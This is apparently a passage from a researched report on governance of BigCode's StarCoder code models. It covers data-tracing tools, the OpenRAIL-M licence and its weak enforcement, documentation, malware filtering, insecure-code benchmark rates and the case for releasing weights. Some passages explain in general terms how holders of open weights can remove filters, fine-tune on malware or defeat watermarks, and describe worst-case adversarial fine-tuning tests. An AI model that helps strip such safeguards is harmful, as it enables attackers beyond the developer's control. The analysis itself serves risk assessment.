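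The search ranks files by similarity, so even an original function will usually get some results, and the user has to judge whether they are close enough to matter. The top result may itself be a copy, possibly with the wrong licence. Li and colleagues warn that neither tool can distinguish protected code from generic code that many programmers would write the same way. The tools also cover only the files BigCode used for training.

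BigCode rebuilt both tools for StarCoder2. The new filter is about 70 GB and includes documentation, textbooks and scientific papers, while the full-text search covers only source code. A user could therefore learn that a passage matches the training data but not find it in the search.

### Software Heritage identifiers

Each SWHID that BigCode published for StarCoder2's source code contains a hash of one file's contents, and the hash changes if a single character changes. A developer can reliably check whether an exact file was in the training data by calculating the file's SWHID and looking for it in BigCode's list, without relying on a central registry.

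The list of SWHIDs is much less useful for tracing generated code. A model usually writes a function or a few lines, while each SWHID in the list identifies a whole file, so the user has to find the right file first. Identical files also share a SWHID, even if they are in repositories with different owners and licences. Lozhkov and colleagues admit that tracing software with SWHIDs "is not an easy task", that it will challenge most, if not all, developers, and that it will take better tools.

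Publishing the identifiers was also one way to meet the archive's conditions. In October 2023 Software Heritage (2023) set out three principles for training models on its archive. Developers must release the model under a suitable open licence, with the documentation and tools needed to use it. They must identify the training data from the archive fully and precisely, for example by publishing SWHIDs. "Where possible", authors should be able to exclude their code before training begins.

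Software Heritage's *Pioneering the Future of Code Preservation and AI with StarCoder2* (2024) describes the model as "fully aligned" with these principles. This is not an independent judgement, because Software Heritage was BigCode's partner and supplied the code. However, BigCode did publish the identifiers and run an opt-out before training. The principles do not require the original code to have a licence, so BigCode could use unlicensed files without violating them.

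Some developers wanted stricter conditions. One, who posts as see shy jo, called the opt-out principle "too weak" and a fig leaf "for extractive behavior". The criticism has some merit, because an author who doesn't know about the training can't ask to be left out.

### Tracing since StarCoder2

Researchers have continued to use BigCode's filter. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026), which studies whether code models prefer buggy code or its corrected version, used Data Portraits to check which versions were in The Stack v2. It describes the stored strings as 50 tokens long instead of 50 characters. If that is right, StarCoder2's filter needs longer passages to find a match than StarCoder's did. The study also warns that when researchers add surrounding code to a short snippet, a match may cover only the added code.

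The public websites are less certain to be working at the end of 2026. Marone and Van Durme promised to maintain theirs for at least one year after publication. Researchers can use the filter without the websites. If a site closes, people can still download the models but lose an easy way to check the models' output.

Software Heritage is working on a broader replacement called CodeCommons. In January 2025, IEEE Spectrum's *CodeCommons Is a New Project for Open Source Coding AIs* reported that the project would spend two years building technology to support the archive's principles. Software Heritage's slides from November 2025 list plans to collect more information about licences, versions and dependencies, and to detect similar code. Better licence records could mean that developers have to treat fewer files as unlicensed, and similarity detection could help find edited copies that a Bloom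 filter misses. Another set of slides, *Open code LLMs and Software Heritage*, describes attributing a model's output as more complex than complying with licences.

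## The licence, the documentation and the case for releasing the weights

BigCode's search tools help users follow the licences on other people's code, but the StarCoder models also have their own licence, OpenRAIL-M. It dates from StarCoder's release on 4 May 2023 and adapts an earlier BigScience licence, according to *BigCode OpenRAIL-M License Agreement*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools. BigCode names Hughes as one of 13 co-authors in its published answers to questions about the licence.

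### What the licence allows and forbids

"RAIL" is short for "responsible AI licence", and the M stands for "model". The licence lets anyone run, change, share or sell the model without paying, and BigCode claims no rights over the code that the model writes. In return, users agree to avoid 14 uses. The full text, in ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigCode Open RAIL-M v1 License Agreement*, forbids people to use the model to do any of the following, among other things:

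- break any applicable law
- generate or spread malware, or anything else meant to harm electronic systems
- generate or spread personal data in order to harm people
- impersonate people to deceive others
- give medical advice as a substitute for a professional's
- make fully automated decisions in justice, policing, immigration or asylum
- publish text or code from the model without saying that a machine generated it.

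BigCode added a malware rule that BigScience's licence did not have. BigCode takes "malware" to imply an intent to harm, so a security researcher who uses StarCoder to build a harmless test sample probably doesn't break the rule.

The labelling rule affects far more people. Read literally, it requires a programmer who lets StarCoder finish a function to say so when posting the program on GitHub. In BigCode's own, milder example, a company that sells a coding assistant must make clear to customers that a model writes the code.

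Anyone who shares the model must pass on the restrictions, or similar ones that serve the same purpose, along with a copy of the licence and the existing documentation. Someone who shares a modified version must also document the changes, with documentation "of the same or better quality". According to BigCode, the model card for a fine-tuned StarCoder must have the same sections as the original, be equally accurate, and describe the changes.

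These duties apply to anyone who offers the model through an API, which counts as sharing it, or trains a new model on StarCoder's output, which counts as modifying it. But companies can write the restrictions into their own contracts in their own words, and Li and colleagues say BigCode wanted a version of the licence that was "more commercially viable".

BigScience's licence also required users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model, but BigCode dropped this useful requirement. If BigCode fixed a dangerous fault in StarCoder, people could lawfully keep using the faulty copy.

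### The open-source objection

BigCode accepts that OpenRAIL-M is not an open-source licence under the standard definition, which the Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains. That definition does not let a licence restrict what people use software for. On 28 October 2024, OSI published a separate definition for AI, which requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0*.

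Few people would defend a right to write ransomware, but some object to a developer deciding which uses are acceptable, because everyone who builds on the model must then check their plans against the developer's list. Some entries are also vague. The ban on breaking "any applicable" law, for example, could cover laws that many people consider unjust.

ScanCode LicenseDB classifies OpenRAIL-M, BigCode's own licence, as "Proprietary Free". BigCode had used ScanCode's categories to help decide which licences counted as permissive for The Stack v2, so it would probably have excluded code released under OpenRAIL-M.

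Supporters reply that openness is a matter of degree. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* calls OSI's position conservative and points out that a substantial proportion of AI models carry such licences. PEReN, a French government centre of expertise on digital regulation, prefers models that are very open but whose licences rule out unethical use.

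McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, measured how common these licences are on Hugging Face. Of the almost 650,000 models there with a licence, 12.1% had one that restricts use and 61.5% had a conventional open-source licence. McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as growing, but also cite an earlier study that put the share of restricted models above 20% after 18 months of growth from mid-2022. The number of restricted models may have risen while their share fell, or the two studies may have counted differently.

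For StarCoder, much of this dispute is about whether to call the models open source. BigCode usually avoids the dispute by calling them "open-access", although it told Stanford CRFM that "the model and supporting data are open source". The more important question is whether the restrictions work.

### Can BigCode enforce the licence?

BigCode relies on other people to report violations by email, on GitHub or on Hugging Face. It also told Stanford CRFM that it has no way to detect code StarCoder generated. If investigators found malware, BigCode could not tell them whether StarCoder had written it.

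The licence reserves the right to restrict the model "remotely or otherwise" when someone breaks the terms, but BigCode concedes that the model has no built-in mechanism for this. A company that hosts StarCoder can cut off a customer, but nobody can remotely disable a downloaded copy.

McDuff and colleagues call tools for tracking whether users obey such licences "severely lacking". Existing scanners can find software under a restricted licence, but they are much worse at detecting how people use it. Danish Contractor, one of the paper's four authors, also co-wrote BigCode's licence. The researchers suggest public complaint channels and, in time, fingerprints in models or watermarks in their output. A watermark would be little help against a determined attacker, who could change how a downloaded model generates text.

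*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that copyright requires human authorship and may not cover model weights, although no court has settled the question. If copyright does not cover the weights, BigCode could not sue for infringement. BigCode's licence partly allows for this because it is also a contract that people must accept before downloading the model. But a contract generally binds only those who agree to it, and someone could get a copy elsewhere without seeing the terms.

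The best argument for the licence is that it influences people who have something to lose. A company that builds a product on StarCoder has lawyers, customers and a reputation, so it will usually prefer to follow the terms. That is plausible, but McDuff and colleagues measured how many developers adopt these licences, not how many users obey them.

### What the documents record

Besides the Governance Card, BigCode published two kinds of documentation:

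- A model card describes a model's performance, technical limits and training data.
- A dataset card describes where the data came from, what changed between versions and what terms apply to people who download it.

The Governance Card is the most unusual of the three, since few developers publish what their data workers earned or how much labour volunteers gave. It also discloses some limits, such as the copies of a project that can stay in the dataset after its author opts out. BigCode also wrote that if it could no longer maintain The Stack, it would stop distributing the dataset in its current form and restrict what people may use it for.

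The card estimates carbon emissions by multiplying the electricity used in training by the carbon intensity of the local supply and by 1.2, to allow for cooling and other overheads. For StarCoderBase, this gives:

89,672 kWh × 0.15495 kg per kWh × 1.2 ≈ 16.7 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent

Hughes and colleagues report emissions of 124 kg for SantaCoder, but their own inputs give 149 kg, so they seem to have left out the overhead. The error is small, and readers can find it only because BigCode published the inputs. StarCoderBase used about 21 times as much electricity as SantaCoder but caused about 112 times the emissions. *BigCode*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, points to location as the reason, since ServiceNow trained SantaCoder in Montreal, where electricity is much cleaner than in Oregon, where StarCoder was trained.

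More seriously, the card's section on the models covers only the licence and the attribution tool. Hughes and colleagues do not say whether BigCode considered alternatives to publishing the weights, such as giving them only to approved researchers, or what test result would have led it to withhold them. Stanford CRFM credited BigCode with disclosing how it decided on release, but BigCode stated only in its answer that it releases the weights openly with restrictions on use. Releasing a model had been BigCode's goal before it announced the project, so it may never have made a separate decision about release.

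Documentation is also less useful if it covers only the original model. ServiceNow publishes model cards for the versions of StarCoder in its products, as the licence requires. Everyone else who modifies the model must document their changes too, but this duty is enforced as weakly as the restrictions on use.

### BigCode's argument for openness

Li and colleagues base their case on 2023 work by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, who studied degrees of openness in AI releases. They argue that closed development tends to concentrate power in the best-resourced organisations. A small internal team may not foresee a model's long-term effects, outside experts can't easily audit it, and other researchers can't build on it. Open development gives more people access and allows audits throughout the process.

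Li and colleagues also acknowledge that wider access makes misuse more likely, and that a company can shut down an API but would find it "nearly impossible" to take back published weights. They conclude that BigCode had to make responsible practices central to its work. Lozhkov and colleagues repeated this passage for StarCoder2 nine months later.

This is a fair list of benefits and risks, but it doesn't show that the benefits outweigh the risks. It supports adding safeguards to an open release more than it supports the release itself.

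The claim about audits has held up well. Salerno and colleagues could measure how much of its training data StarCoder2 had memorised because BigCode had published both the data and the weights. However, that kind of audit requires only the data and a way to query the model, which an API could provide. Researchers need the weights to study the model's inner workings or fine-tune it freely, and an attacker needs them to run it unobserved. BigCode could have published the data and kept the weights on a server. This would have preserved some of the audit benefits and much of the control, but it would have prevented other people from building freely on the model, and allowing them to do so was one of the project's main aims.

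### Hughes's case

Hughes argues more confidently in his April 2024 essay, where he asks who is building generative AI and for whom, and warns that a few companies are creating "locked-down systems" that the public can't examine. In his AI Alliance interview later that year, he says there is "no room for a winner-take-all approach" and that a community can achieve more than any single organisation.

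Hughes responds to concerns about misuse by saying that closed systems have the same risks, including bias and malware generation. He argues that transparency, auditability and the guardrails that developers build are what matter, and that "open systems win, hands down" on those measures.

Hughes is right that keeping weights private doesn't make a model harmless. Lozhkov and colleagues describe how people could use models behind an API to write malware that keeps changing its form to avoid detection. But in his reply Hughes doesn't address the control a developer gives up by publishing weights, since anyone who has them can remove any filter that came with them. Closed systems are better at keeping guardrails in place, although open systems are easier to audit.

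At the end of the essay, Hughes writes that ServiceNow manages risk at every step "from user prompt to output" and keeps people involved. It can do this in products it runs itself, but not in copies of StarCoder that other people run.

ServiceNow's commercial interest in open release centres on Now Assist, its AI product line, which it built partly on fine-tuned versions of StarCoder. Hughes says in the interview that these versions have shown "tremendous value" for customers, and in the essay he calls the mix of outside collaboration and in-house development a "hybrid approach". But ServiceNow would also suffer if a model it helped create became known for causing harm.

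### Malware in the training data

Before releasing The Stack v1.2, BigCode removed 654 files that a scanner on Hugging Face had flagged as unsafe. For StarCoder2, it scanned the data with ClamAV, a free antivirus program, and extra malware signatures from another provider, then removed 59,442 of 654 million files (0.009%). The second scan covered a much larger dataset and used more signatures, so the higher count doesn't mean that malware had become more common.

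A signature is a pattern from known malware, so this kind of scan misses new or rewritten malware. BigCode reports no test of whether removing the files made the models worse at writing malware. A large effect is unlikely, because BigCode removed few files and malware relies heavily on ordinary programming.

Removing a whole subject from the training data can work better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models without text on dangerous biology, and the models resisted long attempts to teach them the subject afterwards. But they could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt. The method would also be hard to apply to malware, because a code model trained without material on files, networks and encryption would not be much use.

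BigCode's Legal, Ethics, Governance Working Group, which Hughes co-led, decided not to publish the malicious files as a dataset, even though security researchers might have found it useful. Li and colleagues give this as an example of how BigCode always chose "the more responsible option". That claim is too strong, because BigCode later used code with no licence. The decision was sensible, although it offers limited protection because anyone can find such files by running ClamAV on public code. Here BigCode put the risk of misuse ahead of the benefits to research, but it did not publish a similar comparison of risks and benefits for the weights.

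### Insecure code

BigCode tested how often the models write code with security flaws by accident. It used 40 scenarios from a benchmark called "Asleep at the Keyboard", in which a model completes a program at a point where a mistake would be dangerous. For example, the model may have to write a database query that, if written carelessly, would let an attacker insert commands. Each model made 25 attempts at each scenario, and BigCode counted how many of the valid programs contained the flaw.

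| Model | Valid programs with the flaw |
|---|---|
| StarCoder2, 3 billion parameters | 12.2% |
| CodeLlama, 13 billion | 30.2% |
| StarCoderBase, 15 billion | 35.6% |
| StarCoder2, 15 billion | 39.2% |
| StarCoder2, 7 billion | 39.8% |

The largest StarCoder2 model did slightly worse than its predecessor, but the difference may not mean much. In BigCode's earlier tests, StarCoderBase's own score varied from 39.8% when it continued a program to 35.9% when it filled a gap in one. Lozhkov and colleagues suggest that StarCoder2's programs had more flaws because more of them worked, which gave flaws more chances to appear. This can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest StarCoder2 model matched or beat StarCoderBase at programming and produced flaws at about a third of the rate.

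These percentages show that users need to check the code, but they don't apply to everyday programming, because the benchmark's designers chose situations where flaws are likely. OpenAI's code-cushman-001 had a rate of 42.3% in the earlier tests, so StarCoder was no worse in this respect than a model people could already rent.

Stanford CRFM counted this benchmark as an evaluation of intentional harm, which is generous because the benchmark measures mistakes that affect well-meaning users, not how much a model helps an attacker. Stanford gave BigCode no points for safeguards built into the model because BigCode had disclosed none.

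### What works against someone who ignores the rules

Lozhkov and colleagues concede that the licence will not stop malicious people from trying to cause harm, and that anyone can run or fine-tune the model at very low cost. The other safeguards vary in how well they hold up:

| Safeguard | Does it work if the user ignores the rules? |
|---|---|
| Masking personal data | Yes, for the data that StarPII found |
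| Removing opted-out code | Yes, unless copies stayed in the dataset |
| Removing known malware | Partly: the user can fine-tune the model on other malware |
| Withholding the malware dataset | Partly: the user can collect malware elsewhere |
| OpenRAIL-M | Only if the user fears legal action |
| Attribution tools | No: the user can leave them out |
| Documentation | No: it informs people but doesn't restrain them |

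The remaining safeguards mainly protect the people whose code and personal details BigCode collected. Little protects people who could be harmed by misuse of the model, so the case for release depends largely on how much StarCoder added to what attackers could already do.

BigCode published no estimate of the effect of releasing a model that nobody can monitor or withdraw. Li and colleagues refer readers to two risk analyses by OpenAI researchers, but those don't measure this effect because they concern Codex, which OpenAI kept behind an API.

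The added risk of releasing the weights was probably small, since attackers could already rent a model about as capable as StarCoder and, by 2024, download rivals to StarCoder2. StarCoder let them work unobserved, but such a weak model was of limited help to a skilled attacker. This argument supports releasing these two models but would not justify releasing a much more capable one.

Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested the risk directly by fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as good as possible at hacking and dangerous biology, as an attacker might. Wallace and colleagues report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that the fine-tuned model was still less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, and at most slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. These results contributed to the decision to release the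 weights.

A test like this is probably the strongest basis for publishing weights, because it measures what an attacker could gain instead of relying on the attacker to follow rules. The strongest objection is that it covers only the methods the testers thought of, and the developer can't take the weights back if someone later finds a better way to fine-tune the model for attacks.
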